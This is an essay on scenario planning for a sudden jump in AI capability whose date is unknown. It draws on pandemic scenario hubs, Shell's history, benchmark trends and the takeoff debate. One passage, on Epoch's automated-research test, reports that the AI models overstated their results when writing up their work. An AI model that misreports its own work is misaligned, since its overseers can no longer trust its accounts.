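# Scenario planning when the date of a sudden jump in AI capability is unknown

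## What conditional scenarios are and why an unknown date matters

Scenario planning is a set of methods for making decisions when the future is too uncertain to plan around a single prediction. Planners describe several futures, work out what would happen in each, and look for actions that would work acceptably in all of them. Companies, armed forces, climate scientists and public health agencies use it. In work on artificial intelligence, planners have to consider a possible jump in the abilities of AI systems, meaning a change far larger or faster than the previous trend implies. Nobody knows when a jump will happen, how large it will be, or whether one will happen at all.

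Suppose an agency protects the computers of hospitals and power stations. If AI systems suddenly became much better at breaking into networks, the agency would want an emergency repair service ready, with trained people, contracts and tested procedures. Setting one up takes a year, which is its lead time, the time between starting a measure and its taking effect. The jump in AI capability may come next month, in three years or never. If it comes next month, the service will be ready eleven months too late, even if the agency starts today. If it comes in three years, an agency that starts today pays for two years of idle capacity and loses the chance to learn more before starting. If it never comes, the money is wasted. A best guess of eighteen months implies starting in six months, which is the right choice in none of the three cases.

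### Forecasts and conditional projections

A forecast describes what is expected to happen, accounting for all known uncertainty. "There is a 30 per cent chance of flooding this week" is a forecast. A conditional projection describes what would happen if stated assumptions held, with no claim that they will. Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, distinguish "what will happen" from "what would happen if". "If the storm turns north, the river will flood by Thursday" is a conditional projection, and it can be sound even if the storm goes south.

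The line between forecasts and scenario projections is not sharp. Runge, Shea and colleagues (2024), in *Scenario design for infectious disease projections*, point out that forecasts also rest on assumptions, for instance about how people will behave. A forecaster includes the uncertainty in those assumptions in the result, while a scenario designer picks the one or two assumptions of most interest and compares alternatives for them. A good projection still gives probabilities for the outcomes under its own conditions, but it usually doesn't give the probability of the conditions themselves. If the modeller adds those probabilities, and the alternatives together cover the whole range of the uncertainty, the weighted combination of the projections is a forecast.

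Climate scientists make the same distinction using the terms "prediction" and "projection". According to *Climate projection*, a glossary entry from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, projections depend on assumptions "that may or may not be realized". In *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell*, Cornelius, Van de Putte and Romani (2005) argue that scenarios are coherent, credible stories about how the world might change, not projections, and warn against confusing them with alternative numbers, such as oil at 20 or 40 dollars a barrel. The epidemiologists' usage is more convenient when the open question is a date, because one can vary the date while holding the rest of the story fixed.

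A scenario set is a group of conditional projections designed to be compared with one another. A scenario axis is a factor that the designer varies across the set. The agency's first axis is whether and when a jump occurs, and each path along it is a branch. A branch either stays on the old trend or leaves it on a given date, called the switch date, with a jump of a given size. The agency starts with three branches: one that switches next month, one that switches in three years, and one that stays on the old trend throughout.

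### Why a single central path misleads

Drawing scenarios on one chart and planning for the middle line can underestimate the peak when the scenarios differ in timing. Juul, Græsbøll and colleagues (2020) illustrate this in *Fixed-time descriptive statistics underestimate extremes of epidemic curve ensembles* with a fable about an island of one million people. A virus has already swept the rest of the world, so the island's epidemiologists know everything about it except when it will arrive. They simulate the epidemic many times, changing only the starting date, and get identical curves shifted along the calendar. They then summarise the curves in the usual way, by plotting the median value for each day with a band around it. From this plot, the islanders prepare for a peak of 2,000 to 3,000 infected people, even though every simulated epidemic peaks above 4,000.

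The simulations contain no mistake, but on any given day only some of the simulated epidemics are near their peak, while the others have not begun or are already over, so the middle value for that day is low. Joined up, the daily values form a long, low curve that no epidemic on the island could follow. The same effect occurs in real forecasting. Juul and colleagues examined 500 curves from the Danish forecasting effort, simulated on the assumption that Danes would stop social distancing, and found that 67 per cent of them peaked above the 75th percentile for the day of their peak. In two ensembles with milder assumptions, the shares were 38 and 54 per cent.

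Their remedy is to keep each curve whole. Analysts can rank entire curves from central to extreme, or count how many contain the event the decision maker fears, such as 300 new hospital patients a day for 20 days running. *The US COVID-19 and Influenza Scenario Modeling Hubs* (Loo, Howerton and colleagues, 2023) describes a related change to joint US influenza projections. The organisers added the size and timing of the peak as separate quantities to project, because differences in timing can be "averaged out" in weekly summaries.

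A jump in AI capability lasts, whereas an epidemic wave subsides. Averaging over possible dates therefore hides how sudden the jump is, rather than how high the wave rises. The mean of the agency's three branches rises a little next month and a little more in three years, and ends somewhere between the old trend and the new level. With many possible dates, these small steps blur into a smooth slope. An agency that planned for the slope would expect to adapt gradually, but it would not have time to do so in any of the branches. The median can mislead even more. It stays on the old trend as long as the branches that have not yet switched hold more than half of the probability, so a jump with a 40 per cent chance of happening would never show up in it.

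Because the future will follow one branch rather than an average of them, the planner should first work out the consequences in each branch separately. Averages can then help the planner compare the overall drawbacks of different actions.

### Not knowing when, and not knowing how large

Planners can work out the dates of some future events because the causes have already happened. Wack (1985), who directed the scenario work at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell through the 1970s, gives the example in *Scenarios* of heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges. The flood will reach Rishikesh within two days, Allahabad three or four days later, and Benares two days after that. A jump in AI capability gives planners no comparable timetable, so they have to think in terms of chances per month or per year.

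Planners can describe the timing of a jump with a hazard rate, which is the rate at which a jump occurs per unit of time, given that it has not yet occurred. Life insurers reason in the same way when they estimate the risk that a customer who has reached seventy will die in the coming year. If the hazard rate is constant, the chance of a jump in the next twelve months is the same after five quiet years as after one, unless the quiet persuades the planner that the rate was lower than they had thought. Even small rates add up over time. Convergence Analysis, a group that applies scenario methods to AI, notes in a discussion of catastrophic risk that a 1 per cent chance each year comes to roughly 63 per cent over a century. The hazard rate might also rise as developers put more money and computing power into research, or fall if the easy advances run out.

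The size of the jump may be uncertain as well as its date. The islanders in the fable knew the exact size but nothing about the date. American modellers faced the reverse in December 2021. The Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus had already appeared, but they knew so little about its severity that they chose a broad range of severity assumptions, as Runge and colleagues recount. Someone planning for an AI jump usually knows neither the date nor the size, and may be tempted to settle both with a single guess. The COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub did this in one round of its work. A caveat in *A Note on Scenario Modeling Hub Round 14* (2022) describes the timing and characteristics of future variants as particularly uncertain, then limits the analysis to one variant, moderately able to evade existing immunity, arising in May 2022. With only one date and one size, a reader cannot tell how much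 worse an earlier or more evasive variant would have been.

The date of the jump and the lead time determine when the agency must start, and the size of the jump determines what it should build. Existing staff might cope with a small jump next month, whereas a large one in three years could need the full repair service and more. Official guidance often specifies either the size or the date and leaves the other vague. For example, the *2026 COVID-19 Summer Outlook* (2026) from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention allows for larger increases if a variant with moderate immune escape becomes predominant, but does not say when in the summer this might happen.

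### From nuclear strategy to epidemic projections

Planning with several futures began in nuclear strategy. According to a profile of Wack in the management magazine strategy+business, Herman Kahn started telling brief stories in the late 1940s about how hostile nations might use nuclear weapons. He was then a young analyst at the RAND Corporation, an American defence research institute. RAND dates its early methodological work on scenario analysis to the late 1950s and 1960s. Kahn went on to found the Hudson Institute, whose *The Use of Scenarios* already describes a scenario as a hypothetical sequence of events with "branching points" that depend on critical choices. It also replies to critics who found such stories divorced from reality that analysts do not use scenarios to make predictions.

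Shell brought the method into business. Its 1965 planning system covered only six years, too short a period for a company whose projects had long lead times, and assumed that existing trends would continue. In 1967 Wack and his colleague Ted Newland joined an exercise at the Hudson Institute, led by Kahn, that looked ahead to the year 2000. Shell began testing scenario planning itself in 1971. The *Harvard Business Review*, introducing Wack's article, credits the technique with having prepared Shell's management for the eventuality, "if not the timing", of the 1973 oil crisis.

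That qualification deserves more attention than it usually gets. Wack describes an early set of four scenarios in which the governments of the oil-producing countries increase their take from each barrel. In all four they do so in 1975, when an existing agreement was up for renegotiation. The price shock came in the winter of 1973–74. Shell's planners had varied the size of the increase and the state of the world economy, but the date was common to the whole set, so the set could not show them what an early shock would look like. (Wack found these scenarios of little use to managers for other reasons, and his team replaced them.)

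There are also reasons to be cautious about the success story as a whole. Wack himself told it in *Harvard Business Review*, and two of the three people who wrote the 2005 account were Shell economists. *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a history based on the scenario archives, describes a "mythologization" of the method by Wack's followers. It argues that Shell also used scenarios to influence how governments and the public saw the future of oil, when producer countries and environmentalists were pressing the idea that oil was a limited resource. The Shell record shows that a large organisation can learn to think through several possible futures, but it is much weaker evidence that doing so benefited the company.

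Climate scientists work on a larger scale. Modelling groups around the world run a small common set of emissions pathways and compare the results. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) set out the newest set in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*. They require every scenario to be plausible but attach no probabilities, because they say probabilistic emissions projections need subjective judgements that the field does not widely share. One pathway, "Medium-to-Low", has a switch date. Harris describes it in *The Carbon Dioxide Removal implications of the new CMIP7 future emission scenarios* as following the Medium course until 2050 and then heading for net-zero carbon dioxide emissions by 2100. The designers chose 2050 as part of the scenario, not as an estimate of when the change will happen. That is reasonable for comparing what different policies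 would do to the climate, but the agency with its one-year lead time also has to judge how probable the early branch is, however uncomfortable that may be, because whether it should start today depends on that probability.

The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub began work in December 2020, when vaccines were about to arrive and existing forecasts reached only one to four weeks ahead. Earlier in the pandemic, Loo and colleagues recall, modelling teams had worked from such different assumptions that their results were hard to compare. In the Hub, independent teams use the same set of "what-if" scenarios to project cases, hospital admissions and deaths months ahead. Its coordinators design the scenarios with public health agencies and combine the teams' results into one projection per scenario. The Hub is still active, and *Assessing the Impact of Timing and Coverage of United States COVID-19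 Vaccination* (2026) presents its nineteenth round of COVID-19 projections, which runs to April 2026.

### How far the epidemic comparison goes

New virus variants are a good comparison for AI jumps because both are discrete events that arrive on dates nobody knows in advance, and the size of their effects becomes clear only afterwards. Variants that the scenarios had not anticipated disrupted half of the Hub's first fourteen public rounds.

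The comparison between AI jumps and new virus variants is weakest on frequency. Laboratories count variants, and Alpha, Delta and Omicron became dominant in turn in the United States within about a year, so modellers soon had some idea of how often to expect another. Large AI jumps have few precedents, and Convergence Analysis notes that many questions about AI risk have no clear reference class, meaning no group of similar past events that could supply a base rate. A hazard rate for an AI jump therefore has much less evidence behind it than one for a new variant, and it would be a mistake to reuse the epidemic numbers along with the method.

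Runge and colleagues always treat a variant's arrival as an uncertainty because nobody controls it. AI developers, however, have some control over the switch date because they can speed up research, slow it down, or hold back a finished system. The same date can therefore be an uncertainty for the security agency and partly a decision for the company building the system. Runge and colleagues give a similar example, in which a vaccination recommendation is a decision for the CDC and an uncertainty for a hospital.

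A jump in AI capability is also hard to date. Howerton and colleagues could date a variant's takeover to the day its share of infections passed 50 per cent nationally, because laboratories were sequencing samples throughout. AI has no agreed equivalent of that threshold, and until a planner defines one, people cannot check when the jump happened.

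## Defining the jump and judging whether one is likely

A definition of the jump is good enough when two people who disagree about AI could look at the same data and agree on whether the jump had happened. It has to specify which measure of capability counts, whether the jump is a single step or a lasting change of pace, how large the change must be, and which event sets the date. Loose definitions cause trouble in this field. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), cites a survey of AI researchers whose median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. The same survey's median for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to put the machines to work, was 2116.

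### What to measure

Most measures of AI capability start from benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines scores from many benchmarks into its Capabilities Index. METR, an independent evaluator, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The Remote Labor Index uses real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and animations. Its main figure is the share of projects in which human judges find the AI's work at least as good as a paid professional's, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

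These measures can give very different results for the same model. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the best score on Epoch AI's index barely changed, rising from 161.7 to 162.5. On the Remote Labor Index, Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8 per cent of projects, roughly double the 8.3 per cent of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, it scored 88 per cent. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* contrasts this with under 10 per cent for Anthropic's Opus 4.5 early in the year. But OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had already reached about 75 per cent, so the field as a whole advanced much less than Anthropic's own scores suggest. A planner who worries about what anyone could do with AI should follow the best score from any developer.

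A narrow test suits a narrow worry, such as hacking, until models reach the maximum score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model launched in September 2026, reports a score of 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a hacking test, so that test cannot show whether the next model is better. Scores on narrow tests also rise by very different amounts. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, Claude Fable 5.2 improved on its predecessor's score from 27.6 to 64.9 per cent on a simulated robotics test, but only from 56.3 to 69.9 per cent on a coding test.

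A change in a test can look like a change in AI capability. TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı* reports that the same model, Claude Fable 5.1, scored 66, 57 and 53 on three successive versions of an index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis issued within about a week. Scoring rules matter too. METR (2026) reports that the time horizon it measured for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depends heavily on how its evaluators detect and treat certain runs. A definition of a jump should therefore name the test version and the scoring rules, and the planner should rescore older models whenever either changes.

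A general index of AI capability would poorly suit the agency that protects hospitals and power stations, because its concern is break-ins to computer networks. It could build a fixed set of practice networks and record the share that the best AI system can break into without human help. Some of the networks should be far too hard for any current system, so that the share can still rise if capability jumps.

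### Level jumps and slope changes

A level jump raises capability once without changing the rate of progress. A slope change raises the rate and keeps it there. Suppose that on the old trend AI systems would reach the level the agency fears in *G* months. After a level jump worth *J* months of progress, they reach it in *G* − *J* months, or at once if *J* is larger than *G*. If progress instead becomes *k* times as fast, they reach it in *G*/*k* months.

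If a dangerous capability is two years away at the current pace, a level jump worth six months of progress leaves eighteen months to prepare, while a slope change that doubles the pace leaves twelve. If the capability is six months away, the same level jump leaves no time and the doubling leaves three months. A slope change therefore disrupts plans for distant dangers more than a level jump does, and the reverse is true for near ones. The two are hard to tell apart in the first few months because one unusually high score fits either.

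### Measuring the size in months

Points on an index mean little outside that index. Epoch AI initially described frontier progress on its index as about 0.6 units a year, and on the present scale the figure is 14 points. Converting a jump into months of progress at the old rate removes the units. The number of months is twelve times the rise in the score, divided by the number of points gained per year under the old trend.

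A definition of a jump has to specify the trend it is measured against as well as its size. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 raised the best score on the index from 169 to 174, according to *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch's newsletter. The best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the five-point increase equaled 12 × 5 / 14, or about 4.3 months of progress. At the 6 points a year that Epoch finds for an earlier generation of models, it would equal ten months.

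Whether 4.3 months of progress amounts to a jump depends on how long the previous record had stood, because the trend would account for all of that progress after more than four months but very little of it after a week. GPT-6 Astra held the previous record, and Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* gives its launch as September 2026. Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November, between six and ten weeks later. The trend would have added 1.5 to 2.6 points in that time, which leaves two to three months of progress that it does not account for.

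A step can also look large because the previous record was low, so it helps to compare the new score with the trend line too. Epoch's line, extended to 12 November, stands at 168.0, which puts Fable 5.2 about six points, or five months, ahead of it. Epoch also gives a range that should contain the next record 90 per cent of the time. For that week the range is 164.5 to 174.1, and the new score falls just inside it. The comparison is approximate because Epoch fitted the line to data from 1 September and changed its statistical method on 4 November.

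On the evidence so far, it seems wrong to call this a jump. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, which runs to 3 December, lists no newer record, though GPT-6.2 Astra has joined Fable 5.2 at the top of the index. Two models near the upper edge of the range are more suggestive than one, and if the next records are also high, a change in slope becomes the better explanation.

### Which date counts

An advance can have three dates: when the developer's own tests first show it, when the public can use the model, and when its use becomes widespread. Sarma and colleagues separate capability, deployment and societal transformation for similar reasons.

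The gap between the first two dates can be short. METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026. The White House had just told OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 to the public yet, as Hashim, in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, recounts, and OpenAI's chief executive told staff that the government would approve access customer by customer. Epoch gives 9 July as the release date. The gap can also be open-ended. Anthropic judged its Mythos system too potent a hacking tool for public release and offered the public a constrained version, Fable 5, according to Faster, Please!'s *What story is Fable telling about the state of AI?*

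Wide use can lag much further behind. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The leading models scored 65 per cent on average. When Epoch repeated the exercise in November with Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, neither met its standard for an employee, although both top its index. Hong and colleagues point out that benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models to do well on benchmarks.

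The agency should date a jump from when attackers could get hold of the system. This is usually its public release, but could be earlier if someone stole the model. A labour ministry would instead want the date of wide use. The agency might say that a jump has occurred when an AI system that outsiders can use is at least twelve months ahead of the trend on the practice networks, with the trend fitted to the two years before the change.

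The agency chose twelve months because its emergency repair service takes that long to set up. If it had planned to have the service ready just when the danger was due on the old trend, a twelve-month jump could leave it a year late. A four-month jump would leave it at most four months late, and existing staff might cope for that long. The definition also covers slope changes, since doubling the pace of progress puts AI systems twelve months ahead of the old trend after one year.

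### How often technologies jump

AI Impacts, a research group, looked for sudden jumps in other technologies and published its results in 2020. It examined nearly forty technological trends, including the height of the tallest structure and the time a message takes to cross the Atlantic. For each new record, the researchers calculated how many years of progress at the earlier rate it represented. They found ten events that each represented more than a century of progress and had good enough data for them to call the result robust. These included the transatlantic telegraph cable of 1858, the first nuclear weapons (measured by explosive power per unit of weight), and a superconductor that worked at far higher temperatures than earlier ones.

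Ten events in nearly forty trends amounts to a low yearly rate, because many of the trends are long. If they averaged a century each, a figure chosen only for illustration, the rate would be about 0.3 per cent a year for any one trend. The sample also leans towards jumps, because the researchers looked for trends in which people suspected one. But a century of progress is a very high threshold. A jump of one year would be enough to put the agency in trouble, and such jumps must be more common. The study is good evidence that huge jumps happen in technology, but a planner could not take a probability for AI directly from it.

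### Sudden scores from steady progress

Language models once seemed to offer more direct evidence of sudden jumps. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), by Wei, Tay and colleagues, described skills that larger models have and smaller ones lack. In multi-digit arithmetic, for example, scores stayed close to zero across a wide range of model sizes and then rose steeply. If abilities really appear this way, extrapolating from smaller models gives no warning of them.

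Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the choice of metric creates much of the apparent suddenness of new abilities. If a task has ten steps and earns credit only when all ten are right, a model that gets each step right with probability *p* succeeds with probability *p*¹⁰. As *p* rises evenly from 0.6 to 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the success rate goes from under 1 per cent to 3, 11 and 35 per cent. When the researchers gave partial credit for arithmetic instead, the sudden rises became smooth. They also found that over 92 per cent of the emergent abilities claimed for one large collection of tests appeared under two strict metrics, and they produced similar "emergence" in image models by deliberately choosing a strict metric.

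That does not settle the matter. Strict scoring is often appropriate, since a sum that is only partly correct is still wrong. Du and colleagues also reported in 2024 that some abilities appear only once a model's general prediction error falls below a certain level, even under smoother metrics.

The dispute matters less to the agency than it first appears, because the hospital faces a real jump either way. A break-in succeeds only if every step does, so attackers' success rate can rise sharply while their tools improve steadily at each step. A planner who also records success at the individual steps has a chance of seeing the jump coming, which is a good reason to keep a smooth measure alongside the strict one. *AI #197*, in the newsletter thezvi, reports a related proposal by OpenAI to track the perplexity of its base models over time. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text,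 and it usually falls smoothly as models grow.

### Trend breaks since 2024

The best-documented jump in AI so far came with reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI released the first in September 2024. To test whether progress had sped up, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to each of four measures. The paper fitted each curve to the early data only, checked how well the curve predicted the following months, then added another data point and repeated the exercise. This guards against choosing curves that fit past data well but predict poorly.

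Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, fit the data best on three measures (Epoch's index, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests). Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and improved two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives models five attempts to submit working code without outside tools, and it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a break would have been hard to detect. Epoch also warns that the other three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and developers can train models intensively. The speed-up may be smaller in other fields.

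Epoch's later figures let us estimate the size of the jump. On 12 September 2024, the trend line for reasoning models was at 137.3 and the line for older models was at about 132.6. The gap of 4.7 points equaled roughly nine months of progress at the old pace of 6 points a year. The pace then rose to 14 points a year, which over the next two years added 16 points beyond what the old pace would have given, so the faster pace mattered far more than the initial jump.

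The date of the acceleration is less certain than its existence. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found a 90 per cent acceleration in the index, which it dated to April 2024, and a 40 per cent acceleration in METR's time horizon, which it dated to October 2024. In its newsletter, Epoch AI describes the change in the index as a rise from about 8 to 15 points a year, but warns that data from before 2023 are very uncertain. Even with two years of hindsight and largely the same index, Epoch AI's two analyses of the index date the break five months apart.

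A further acceleration may be under way. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, from the newsletter thezvi, summarises METR's investigation of how much AI speeds up research inside Anthropic. METR estimates that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to research probably accounts for most of the acceleration. The data on public models alone would also fit a single jump at Mythos with no change in the rate of progress, but a faster rate fits better once METR includes Anthropic's unreleased models. An outside planner, who sees only the public models, could easily mistake a single jump for a faster rate of progress, or the reverse.

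Epoch's public scores also suggest an acceleration, though more weakly. The best score rose at about 13 points a year from September 2024 to October 2025, and at about 18 points a year from then until June 2026. The comparison is crude because the October 2025 record was two points below the trend line. Rising spending may also explain part of any acceleration. Epoch estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing is quadrupling each year.

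In the February 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment by more than a hundred experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) consider it plausible that AI progress between now and 2030 will slow or plateau, continue at current rates, or accelerate dramatically. Progress could slow or plateau if data or energy run short, for instance, and could accelerate if AI systems begin to speed up AI research. If METR is right about Anthropic, that speed-up has already begun.

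### What might follow automated AI research

Recursive self-improvement is a feedback loop in which an AI system improves itself and so becomes better at improving itself. In the full version, an AI system designs its own successor without human help. According to The Decoder, Anthropic said in June 2026 that nobody had achieved this. Jack Clark, one of the company's founders, puts the chance of it happening by the end of 2028 at 60 per cent. People who agree with him about the date can still disagree about what would follow, which is the subject of the takeoff debate.

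People who expect a gradual takeoff point out that AI systems will be mediocre at research before they are excellent at it. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2018 that developers will use the mediocre systems as soon as they are useful, so the acceleration will build up over years rather than start on a particular day. Conditions at OpenAI look rather like this. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its AI agents completed 23 per cent of research tasks of two to four hours on their own in March 2026 and 46 per cent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The agents succeeded in 79 per cent of cases at monitoring training runs, but in only 25 per cent at writing code for the systems that run finished models. OpenAI cautions that part of the rise may reflect changes in which tasks researchers delegate, as Infobae's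 *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) also reports.

However, gradual automation need not produce gradual acceleration. Suppose AI does a share *s* of the research almost instantly and people do the rest at their old speed. Research then runs 1/(1 − *s*) times as fast, which is twice as fast with half of the work automated, ten times with 90 per cent, and a hundred times with 99 per cent. Nearly all of the acceleration comes when AI takes over the last few tasks.

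The argument for a rapid takeoff depends on what happens once AI does all the research, and Eth and Davidson set out the condition for one in 2025. Let *r* be the number of times that software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort put into it doubles. Once AI does all the research, better software also means more research effort. In the simplest model, each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^((1 − *r*)/*r*) times as long as the one before. If *r* is 1.5, each doubling takes about a fifth less time than the last, and progress keeps accelerating. If *r* is 0.7, each takes about a third longer, and progress slows down. Nobody has a reliable value of *r* for the most advanced AI systems, and it may fall as researchers use up the easier ideas. The simple model also assumes that research needs only thinking, but AI research also needs chips to run experiments.

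That objection is the core of the third view, which holds that bottlenecks will keep the acceleration small. Good ideas may be scarce, as well as chips. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch test that asked AI models to invent a training method as good as one from a recent human paper they had never seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The AI models ran experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent (Owen, 2026). The models overstated their results when they wrote up their work. Similarly, the OpenAI researchers responsible for GPT-6 Astra's initial training credited people with all of the central ideas they identified.

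The test covers only one method, though, and both models already have successors. Infobae reports that some OpenAI researchers developed ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra in conversation with Codex, its coding assistant, and that one researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for much longer. METR observed no bottleneck at Anthropic that would stop the acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the detailed analysis, so outsiders cannot check it. Even a real bottleneck would not guarantee smooth progress. If poor judgement is holding AI researchers back, the first model with good judgement could bring a larger jump than many small improvements would have.

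The present evidence fits the gradual view best, mostly because automation is still only partial. But partial automation is also what one would see early in a rapid takeoff. I do not think a planner can responsibly drop any of the three views.

### Deciding whether the jump deserves its own axis

Each added axis multiplies the number of possible scenarios. In *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022) divided the future of AI into 14 dimensions, including the speed of takeoff, with three or four possible conditions for each. This gave 15,116,544 combinations. They asked experts to rate the likelihood and impact of each condition, and removed self-contradictory combinations. A planning team can work through perhaps half a dozen scenarios, so it can't use most uncertainties as axes.

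Sarma and colleagues advise planners to concentrate on scenarios that are "plausible, consequential, and demanding of preparation". An axis should meet a stricter version of the last condition, which is that knowing whether the jump will happen could change a decision. The agency can check this by writing down what it would do if it knew that no jump would come in the next three years, or that one would come in eighteen months. It would wait and learn more in the first case, but would have to start its repair service within six months in the second. The jump is also plausible, given what happened in 2024, and an early one could leave hospitals without the service for a year, so it should be an axis.

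A hospital deciding whether to keep offline copies of its patient records faces the same jump, with the same probability and similar consequences. It should keep the copies whether or not the jump comes, so it does not need the axis.

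## Choosing the branches and their switch dates

Once the agency gives the jump its own axis, it has to choose which points on it to work out in detail. The jump could come in any of the next 36 months, later, or never, and the agency can't plan for every case. Runge and colleagues treat this kind of choice as a problem in experimental design. Each scenario is like a treatment, and the designer looks for the few treatments whose comparison answers the question.

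### From a question to a set of scenarios

The designer first defines the purpose of the exercise and identifies who will use it. The designer then chooses the axes, picks the levels (the values each axis takes) and specifies everything the scenarios have in common. At the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, this process took between 3 and 86 days per round, with a median of about a month.

Whether a factor is a decision or an uncertainty depends on the audience and can change over time. Runge and colleagues class vaccination and social distancing as decisions in the Hub's first four rounds, when health agencies were still working out how hard to push them. By Round 5, in May 2021, the agencies seemed resigned to whatever people chose to do, so Runge and colleagues class both factors as uncertainties. For the agency that protects hospitals, the decision is when to start its repair service.

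Designers usually pick the axes by judgement, sometimes with a simplified model, and they can pick badly. In January 2022 the COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub built four scenarios by crossing two uncertainties about the Omicron variant, its severity and its ability to evade immunity. The assumptions about immunity had little effect on the projections, so the four scenarios were closer to two. A quick trial with rough numbers can show that an axis makes little difference before anyone spends a month on it.

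Runge and colleagues suggest setting the levels of an uncertainty at the ends of an 80 to 95 per cent confidence interval, or at more extreme values if the aim is to explore surprises. If the levels are close together, it is reasonable to interpolate linearly between them. Levels that are far apart cover more possibilities and make differences easier to see, but some of the resulting scenarios may turn out to be implausible. By the time the Hub published the results for its broad range of Omicron severities, on 4 January 2022, it considered only the two low-severity scenarios plausible. The broad range still seems justified, since nobody could be sure in mid-December which half of the scenarios would remain plausible.

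Holding everything else constant lets a reader attribute the difference between two scenarios to the axis. Where possible, modellers also pair their simulations, so that a run in one scenario has the same starting conditions and sampled values as its partner in another. Pairing is easy to apply to switch dates. The agency's branches should share the old trend, the hospitals and the series of ordinary attacks until one of them switches. Any difference between two branches before either has switched is a mistake.

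### Crossing a decision with an uncertainty

Runge and colleagues distinguish six purposes for a scenario set. The simplest is to compare interventions, in which case both axes can be decisions, such as hiring repair staff and buying spare equipment. Four purposes call for uncertainties only:

- Sensitivity analysis measures how much each uncertainty contributes to the outcome, which helps researchers decide what to study.
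- Situational awareness gives decision makers a plausible range for what is coming.
- Horizon scanning takes the uncertainties to their plausible extremes, in the hope that people will think of new responses.
- Forecasting needs scenarios that together cover the whole uncertainty, and a probability for each.

The remaining purpose is to find the value of information. To do this, the designer pairs each option with different values of an uncertain factor. Runge and colleagues consider this design the most important for a decision maker because it tests whether the best option stays the best when that factor changes.

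The agency made a rough comparison of this kind when it decided to make the jump a scenario axis. Suppose it can approve its repair service now or a year from now. If a jump comes in eighteen months, waiting leaves hospitals without the service for six months. If no jump comes, waiting saves a year of costs. Because the better choice depends on the jump, the agency should be willing to pay for better information about it.

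The Hub used this design in six of its first seventeen rounds, and the preferred intervention never changed. Runge and colleagues call that a relief for decision makers but ask whether the Hub picked the uncertainties that mattered most to the decisions.

Another possible explanation is that the Hub projected cases, hospital admissions and deaths, but not the cost of vaccinating people. More vaccination prevents some illness with or without a new variant, so it will nearly always look better on the Hub's measures. *Long-term vaccination strategies to mitigate the impact of SARS-CoV-2 transmission* (Hogan, Wu and colleagues, 2023), a modelling study from Imperial College London, shows how much difference costs can make. It compared booster programmes with and without a new variant that replaces Omicron during October 2023. It considered three such variants: one more severe, one better at evading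 immunity, and one with both properties.

In a high-income country that had already had large epidemics, preventing one hospital admission with yearly boosters for people over 60 required 255 doses if no new variant came and 51 if the worst one did. At an illustrative 20 dollars a dose, that is about 5,100 dollars per admission prevented without a new variant and 1,000 with the worst one. A health service willing to pay 3,000 dollars per admission prevented would therefore run the programme only if it expected the variant. If it considered only admissions, it would run the programme either way, because boosters prevent some in both cases. For every branch, the agency should therefore record both the money spent and the number of months that hospitals are exposed without a repair service.

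### How the Hub introduced its hypothetical variants

Most of the Hub's rounds had four scenarios, which combined two levels of one factor with two levels of another. In Round 13, published in April 2022, the first factor was how quickly immunity fades, with a median of either ten months or four. The second was whether a new variant moderately able to evade immunity began circulating in the United States on 1 May 2022. The Hub projected 95,800 deaths over the following year with slow fading and no variant (95 per cent interval 9,000 to 324,000), and 211,000 with fast fading and the variant (52,000 to 466,000).

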